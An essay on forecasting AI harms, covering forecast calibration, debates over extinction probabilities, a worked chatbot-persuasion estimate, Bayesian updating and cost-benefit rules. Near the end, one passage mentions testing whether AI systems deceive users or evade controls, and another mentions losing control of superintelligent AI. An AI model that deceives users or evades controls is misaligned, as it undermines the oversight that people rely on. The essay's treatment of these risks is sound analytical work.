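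The forecast of an epidemic itself will be almost impossible to check, because one year without an epidemic provides almost no evidence about which estimate of the risk is right. Someone who thinks 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be the true risk for 2028 should still give the higher figure a 49.7% chance of being right if the year passes without such an epidemic.

### Did people underrate AI's abilities and overrate its harm?

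In biology, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory trial. Test results may be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices, who also need practical skill and have to know what to ask. But the trial used models from the middle of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, released later that year, could give non-experts meaningful help. Some forecasters may therefore have been wrong only about when AI would provide that help.

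Outside biology the pattern is less consistent. By 2025 the forecasts for two of the five benchmarks were almost exactly right, and the forecast for a third was too high. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecast. Warnings about deepfakes in 2024 were exaggerated, but British officials correctly predicted more cyberattacks. Most of the people who made those warnings did not take part in the tournaments, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone held both mistaken views at once.

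Counting how many forecasts were too high or too low can make even perfectly calibrated forecasters seem to underrate AI's abilities and overrate its harms. Any probability below 100% looks too low if the event happens, and any probability above zero looks too high if it doesn't. Forecasts about abilities are often about when a model will pass some threshold, and models have passed many, while forecasts about harm are often about rare disasters. A fair test would need many numerical forecasts of harm, including common harms such as fraud.

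That test isn't possible yet. The evidence is enough to conclude that participants in the 2022 tournament underrated AI progress over the following three years. The evidence on harm is limited to one small laboratory trial, a few official forecasts about cyberattacks and many vague warnings.

### Can a probability of catastrophe guide policy?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on them.

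Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, but they think nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit the Earth, because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement, which a government might trust if the forecaster had a good enough record.

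Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't reveal a tendency to exaggerate small risks, which they call "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Because their forecasts differ only for very unlikely events, and only slightly, it would take roughly a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better.

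That claim is too strong, because it is much easier to detect the cautious forecaster by counting how many of the events they gave 1% actually happened. In the example, about 0.5% of them would, and roughly 2,600 forecasts are enough to tell 0.5% from 1%. If the true chance were one in a million, as few as 300 forecasts without a single event would make 1% look doubtful. People can collect forecasts on this scale. *The knowability of the future* analyses about a million contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and finds that the prices were well calibrated overall. But no such check can show that someone who is calibrated about elections is also calibrated about extinction, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument.

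Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they think forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile and that success at it is evidence of skill. They disagree with Hickman about whether that skill carries over to forecasting extinction. The tournament's results, published a year later, support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, because forecasters' accuracy over three years gave no indication of whose estimates of extinction to believe.

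The same results also weaken their advice that anyone who did use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower numbers, because superforecasters usually beat specialists. The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on the tournament's four AI results but better in the laboratory trial, so there isn't much reason to defer to either group.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why the estimates may be too high. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why the estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty means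 the risk could be higher as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

Another reader pointed out that forecasters rarely say how much prevention they assume. They may give a low estimate because they think AI is unlikely to be dangerous, or because they expect people to work hard enough to make it safe. Only the first reason suggests that a government can relax.

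A figure like 3% probably shouldn't be put into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. But a government that ignores all such figures still has to decide whether to act, and even doing nothing depends on a judgement about the risk. If that judgement is stated as a number, with reasons and a range, other people can at least see it and argue with it.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how much AI could change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly to get early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers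 rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They also want society to become more resilient, which would reduce the damage from many kinds of failure without requiring agreement on the probability of extinction.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters themselves. In Metaculus's contests, a team of the best AI forecasters trailed a team of human professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, statistically indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar tie on its own benchmark in July (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

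These contests mostly use ordinary questions whose answers are soon known. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well AI handles conditional questions, which connect a capability to a harm.

AI models could forecast thousands of questions cheaply, but asking several models the same question may add little accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, since everyone who gives an event a 60% chance errs in the same direction if it doesn't happen. But if the three models' errors are similar in size, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging their forecasts would cut the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

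## How to put a number on a feared AI harm

Most of the warnings about election deepfakes couldn't be scored, because nobody had said how much harm to expect or by when. A forecaster who wants to avoid this can work through eight steps:

1. Write a question with a measure, a threshold and a date.
2. Split the harm into factors and give each one a range.
3. Compare the ranges with several reference classes.
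4. Discount any effect that comes from a study in which people had to see the message.
5. Estimate the harm again for stated levels of AI capability.
6. Forecast it with and without mitigation.
7. Write down in advance which observations would change the estimate, and by how much.
8. Score the result.

Risk modellers already work in roughly this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar six-step method. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what that means.

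### Writing the question

Suppose a country has 100 million voters, and someone fears that campaign chatbots will swing its election in November 2028. (Numbers in this example are invented unless a source is given.) "Will chatbots undermine the election?" is too vague to answer. "Will campaign chatbots change more than 100,000 votes?" is much better, but nobody can tell from the election result how many votes chatbots changed. The question should also specify what would settle it, such as an experiment in which campaigns keep their chatbots away from randomly chosen voters. If nobody is likely to run one, it's better to ask about something a survey can measure, such as how many voters talked with a campaign chatbot.

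The Forecasting Research Institute's question about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 is a good example to follow because it specified a cause, a death toll and a year. The institute repeated the question for 13 AI capabilities.

### Ranges and reference classes

For the chatbot example, the factor formula reduces to four numbers:

votes changed = voters × share who talk to a chatbot × share of those who change their vote × share not replaceable by older means

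Suppose that in an election with 100 million voters, 5% talk to a campaign chatbot, 1% of those people change their vote, and advertisements or canvassers would have changed half of those votes anyway. The chatbot then changes an additional 100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 25,000 votes. If 60% of voters talk to a chatbot, the number rises to 300,000.

The forecaster is sure of only the first of these numbers, so the other three need ranges. Each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In the last column, one factor varies while the others stay at their best guesses.

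| Factor | Best guess | 90% range | Votes changed across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who talk to a chatbot | 5% | 1% to 25% | 5,000 to 125,000 |
| Share of those who change their vote | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 5,000 to 125,000 |
| Share not replaceable by older means | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 15,000 to 40,000 |

Multiplying the three lowest values gives 600 votes and multiplying the three highest gives a million, but all three factors are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If the factors vary independently, and each is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low, the 90% range for the total is about 2,400 to 260,000. The chance that chatbots change more than 100,000 votes is then about 16%. The average is about 68,000, higher than the middle estimate of 25,000, because a few very large outcomes pull it up.

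A team can get better ranges by asking several people. Murray, Barrett and colleagues have experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again. Each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The researchers also falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert reviewer to test whether he was paying attention, and he objected to all three.

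Reference classes help correct ranges that come from imagination. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock's example of forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For the chatbots, one reference class is ordinary campaign contact before general elections, which Kalla and Broockman estimate changes 0.13% of votes, or 3,250 votes in this case. Another is campaigning on ballot measures, where their average effect of 3.2 percentage points would give 80,000. The election in the example is for candidates, so it belongs mainly in the first class, and the best guess of 1% looks rather high. To defend it, the forecaster would have to explain why a chatbot should be nearly eight times as persuasive as ordinary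 contact.

### Replacing guesses with measurements

Researchers have measured something close to two of the three uncertain factors. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 5,273 American adults. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterms. Those were general assistants rather than campaign chatbots, so 8% probably overstates the reach in this example. A reach of 60% would exceed the share of adults who currently use chatbots at all.

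The field test in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* is closer to what a campaign would do. Only 0.9% of the people who saw its advertisement wrote at least two messages. The paper extrapolates this rate to 130 million American adults and estimates 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. It assumes each conversation has the five-point effect that its survey experiment still found after five weeks, and it doesn't subtract votes that older methods would have won.

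With a reach of 0.9% and an effect of five points, the example gives about 22,000 votes, close to the original 25,000. The two figures agree only by coincidence, since the reach is less than a fifth of the original guess and the effect is five times as large.

The five points also need a discount because they come from paid participants who had to talk to the chatbot. Experts surveyed for *Framework* thought a video advertisement would work 14% as well in ordinary life as in a study. Applying that to the chatbot leaves about 3,000 votes. The stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues offers a rough check on the 14%. Hidden arguments had about 19% of the effect of an open conversation among people who encountered them, and about 9% when averaged over everyone in the group. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, keeping 10% to 20% of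 a survey effect seems a reasonable starting point for political persuasion.

This discount is easy to apply twice. Velez and colleagues' estimate of one percentage point is already an average over everyone in the stealth group, including the 40% who never saw the assistant mention basic income. Multiplying it by the 60% who did see a mention would discount for the missing exposure again. The correct multiplier is the share of voters who use such an assistant.

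Ratings of how persuasive a message seems shouldn't go into the formula. The *Framework* paper criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings to assess the persuasion risk of its o1 model, because they rarely correlate with whether the message changes anyone's mind.

Nobody has measured the remaining factor, the share that older means could not replace. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* identifies how often AI displaces other persuasion as an important question for future research. But in the example, knowing the exact share would still leave the total between 15,000 and 40,000 votes, unless the guessed range is badly wrong. Reach and effect matter more, and reach is much easier to measure because a survey question is enough. To measure the effect to within half a percentage point, an experiment like Velez and colleagues' would need about 76,000 people, 30 times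 as many as answered their final survey.

Reach is also more likely than persuasiveness to change a lot. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. It's hard to imagine chatbots becoming twelve times as persuasive by 2028, but their reach could grow twelvefold, from 5% to 60%, if the assistants people already use began taking sides.

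### Conditions, mitigation and scoring

A forecast that covers every possible future at once is hard to update, so it helps to estimate the harm under specific conditions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues do this with benchmarks. They choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts to assume, for each one, that it is the hardest a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly estimates how epidemic risk would change if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

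For the chatbots, the conditions might look like this:

| Situation in November 2028 | Chance | Votes changed | Chance × votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots about as persuasive as in 2026 | 60% | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Campaign chatbots twice as persuasive in the same survey test | 35% | 50,000 | 17,500 |
| Popular assistants take sides, reaching 60% of voters | 5% | 300,000 | 15,000 |

The average is 47,500 votes, and nearly a third of it comes from a situation with a 5% chance. Each row should have its own range, narrower than before, because the table now accounts for some of the uncertainty. If an assistant is caught campaigning in 2027, the forecaster can move to the bottom row without starting again.

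Forecasts should also give separate numbers for harm with and without mitigation. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if a mission were certain to divert an asteroid, that would be a terrible reason to cancel the mission. In the chatbot example, a law limiting unsolicited automated messages might halve reach and cut the total to 12,500 votes. Requiring chatbots to say that they are AI would probably do much less, because in the *Framework* experiment a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

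Before seeing the evidence, the forecaster should decide what would change the estimate, since it's easy to explain away a surprise afterwards. Parry and colleagues had forecasters do this for the trial of AI in biology. If half the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, the median forecaster would put the risk of a major outbreak at 1.3%, and if only 5% succeeded, at 0.3%. For the chatbots, the forecaster could commit to raising the estimate to 100,000 votes if a survey shows that 20% of voters have talked with a campaign chatbot. The forecaster could also commit to cutting it to 5,000 if a large field experiment finds an effect of 0.2 percentage points.

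The 16% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.03 if an experiment then shows that chatbots changed fewer than 100,000 votes, and 0.71 if it shows they changed more. The forecasts of reach and effect are worth scoring separately, because a forecaster can get the total right through two errors that cancel out.

### Updating on a warning

Suppose a research group now warns that chatbots will change more than 100,000 votes. How much should the forecaster's 16% rise? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

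new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the harm is coming ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Say the group has warned about 80% of the harms that later happened and 20% of those that didn't. Its warning multiplies the odds of harm by 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The odds before the warning were 0.16 ÷ 0.84 = 0.19, so the new odds are 0.76, which is a probability of 43%. A second warning from an equally accurate, independent group would raise this to 75%. If the second group is only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 43%. People made the mistake of treating Cambridge Analytica's boasts and its critics' alarm as independent evidence.

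"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of harmless cases that draw a warning, which is 20% here and is the rate used in Bayes' rule. It can also mean the share of warnings that are wrong, which depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If the same group warns about harms with a 1% chance of happening, about 96% of its warnings will be wrong, even though each warning quadruples the estimated odds of harm.

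Tornado warnings show that a source can be useful despite being wrong most of the time. *False alarms and close calls* reports that 76% of American tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms. If the chance of a tornado in an area on a stormy day is 1% before a warning, the warning raises it to 24%. That multiplies the odds by about 31, so it would be a serious mistake to ignore the warnings because three in four are wrong. The paper also questions the common belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond.

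No source of warnings about AI has a record like this. The catalogues of past scares can't supply one either, because they leave out the harmless technologies that nobody warned about. The forecaster therefore has to guess the two chances and should treat the multiplier as a range, like any other factor.

### When multiplying makes the estimate too low

Splitting a forecast into parts can also understate a danger. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the chances together. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% each, the remaining two stages would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

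The low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence of a mistake. The chance of passing the fifth stage should have been estimated for a candidate who had already passed the first four, who would be stronger than Trump looked in 2015. People find it hard to raise an estimate this much for a success they have only imagined. Silver's list also included a convention fight that Trump never had to win, because he had collected enough delegates beforehand.

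Multiplying the probabilities of the many stages leading to a harm can make the harm look less likely than it is, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. If an outcome requires ten stages and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the outcome has a 35% chance. Someone who cautiously gives each stage 70% will arrive at 3%.

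The chatbot estimate can also be discounted twice for the same reasons. The guess that 1% of people who talk to a chatbot change their vote already allows for those who don't pay attention, don't trust the chatbot, forget the argument or don't vote. A sceptic might still halve the estimate for each of these four reasons. Each halving sounds sensible, but together they cut 25,000 votes to about 1,600 by counting the same reasons again.

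Treating related steps as independent can also do serious harm outside forecasting. In 1999 a British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had told the jury that the chance of two unexplained cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million, as Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains. He had multiplied the chance of one such death, about one in 8,500, by itself. But whatever caused the first death might also have endangered the second child. If, for example, one cot death raised the chance of another to one in 100, two would happen in one family in 850,000, about 85 times as often as he claimed. A court overturned the conviction in 2003.

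Yudkowsky recommends never multiplying stages in this way. That seems too strong, because the method works well for some engineered systems, and the alternative is often a single guess that nobody can inspect. Several checks make it safer:

- For each step, describe the world in which all the earlier steps have already happened, and estimate the chance in that world.
- Look for other routes to the same harm and add their probabilities.
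- Estimate two or three steps together as one, and see whether the answer matches their product.
- Apply the same method to past events that did happen. If it gives nearly all of them a 2% chance, the stages are too pessimistic.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues use similar rules. They leave out steps that aren't strictly necessary for an attack, avoid counting the same obstacle twice, and don't split a step when there is already data on how often it succeeds. Another solution is a Bayesian network, a model in which the chance of each step can depend on what happened earlier, but it can require many estimates. A step that depends on five earlier yes-or-no events needs 32 probabilities, and experts are unlikely to have a well-founded opinion on each.

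An alarmist can inflate an estimate by listing many routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the true chance of each is 0.5%, the total is only about 5%.

### When an unlikely harm justifies action

As with a smoke detector, a harm doesn't have to be likely to be worth preventing. Action is worthwhile if:

probability × loss × share of the loss that action prevents > cost of acting

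Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a country's payment system next year and cost $50 billion. A backup system would cost $150 million a year and prevent 40% of the damage. It would reduce the expected loss by 0.02 × $50 billion × 0.4 = $400 million, so it is worth buying, even though there is a 98% chance that nobody will need it that year.

Under this rule, the forecast only has to be precise enough to show whether the risk is above 0.75%, because 0.0075 × $50 billion × 0.4 = $150 million, the cost of the backup. Two forecasters who put the risk at 2% and 10% should both buy it. More research would be useful only if somebody had a good argument that the risk was below 0.75%.

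Aviation regulators act on far smaller probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that American rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, if a country's aircraft fly 100 million hours a year, one such failure could be expected every decade.

When a forecast is a range, the rule needs its average rather than its middle estimate, because a decision about prevention has to account for rare outcomes as well as likely ones. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the factors are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, which is a fair point about what will probably happen. If the law that halves the reach of campaign chatbots costs $2 million, then under the middle estimate of 25,000 votes it protects 12,500 votes at $160 each. Under the average of 68,000, it protects 34,000 at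 about $59 each. Whether either price is worth paying is a political judgement.

### Risks without precedent

The procedure works best for harms that resemble past ones and leave a society able to correct its forecast afterwards, as a plane crash does, and human extinction meets neither condition. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the reference classes proposed for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. They object to basing policy on numbers with so little evidence behind them, though not in principle to giving unique events a probability.

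One reply is to use imperfect reference classes anyway. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimates the probability of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on the classes used and how they are combined. Freitas Groff takes this as a non-speculative reason for concern. Narayanan and Kapoor could also cite the result for their own view, because the highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest. The range is much too wide to settle whether to stop AI development, but it could support a precaution that would be worthwhile even at 1 in 10,000.

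Another reply is that people can assess the risk of a disaster that has never happened by studying the smaller events that could lead to it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident from smaller events that engineers could observe, such as component failures and human errors. Researchers can likewise test whether AI systems deceive their users or evade controls. But Jackson and colleagues point out that this method works only if people can list in advance the ways a system can fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI.

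An incomplete list matters most when the estimate is very low. Suppose a model puts some AI risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that forecasters should include this kind of uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him and agree that this is reasonable, but they point out that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, so the final number is partly a guess. This seems right, and it means that very low estimates deserve as much suspicion as high ones.

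Researchers have also tried to compensate for the lack of feedback by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In some studies, including one on Covid-19 policies, this produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method is less promising for forecasting extinction, because forecasters who share a mistaken assumption can predict each other's answers perfectly.

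The cost rule can justify any precaution if the possible loss is large enough, and this weakness is at its worst here. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. The same problem arises when the loss is finite. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would seem to justify drastic measures even if the 1% is a guess. A partial solution is to compare specific policies, including their own risks. A pause in AI development might delay a catastrophe, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead, and a forecaster has to estimate both effects.

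Comparing policies also avoids a difficulty raised by the reader with the asteroid example. Forecasters can estimate what climate change would do if nobody tried to limit it, but AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies will always make some effort to control their systems. Their customers want products that do what they're told. Forecasters can still estimate the risk with and without required outside safety tests and compare the two, although both numbers would be very uncertain.

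The same probability can call for different responses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser on this point. If engineers have inspected a dam and put the chance of collapse at 1%, there may be little more to learn, and the owner should decide whether to repair it. If the 1% is instead the median of guesses that range from nearly zero to 12%, it makes more sense to start with cheap or easily reversed precautions and pay for research that could narrow the range.
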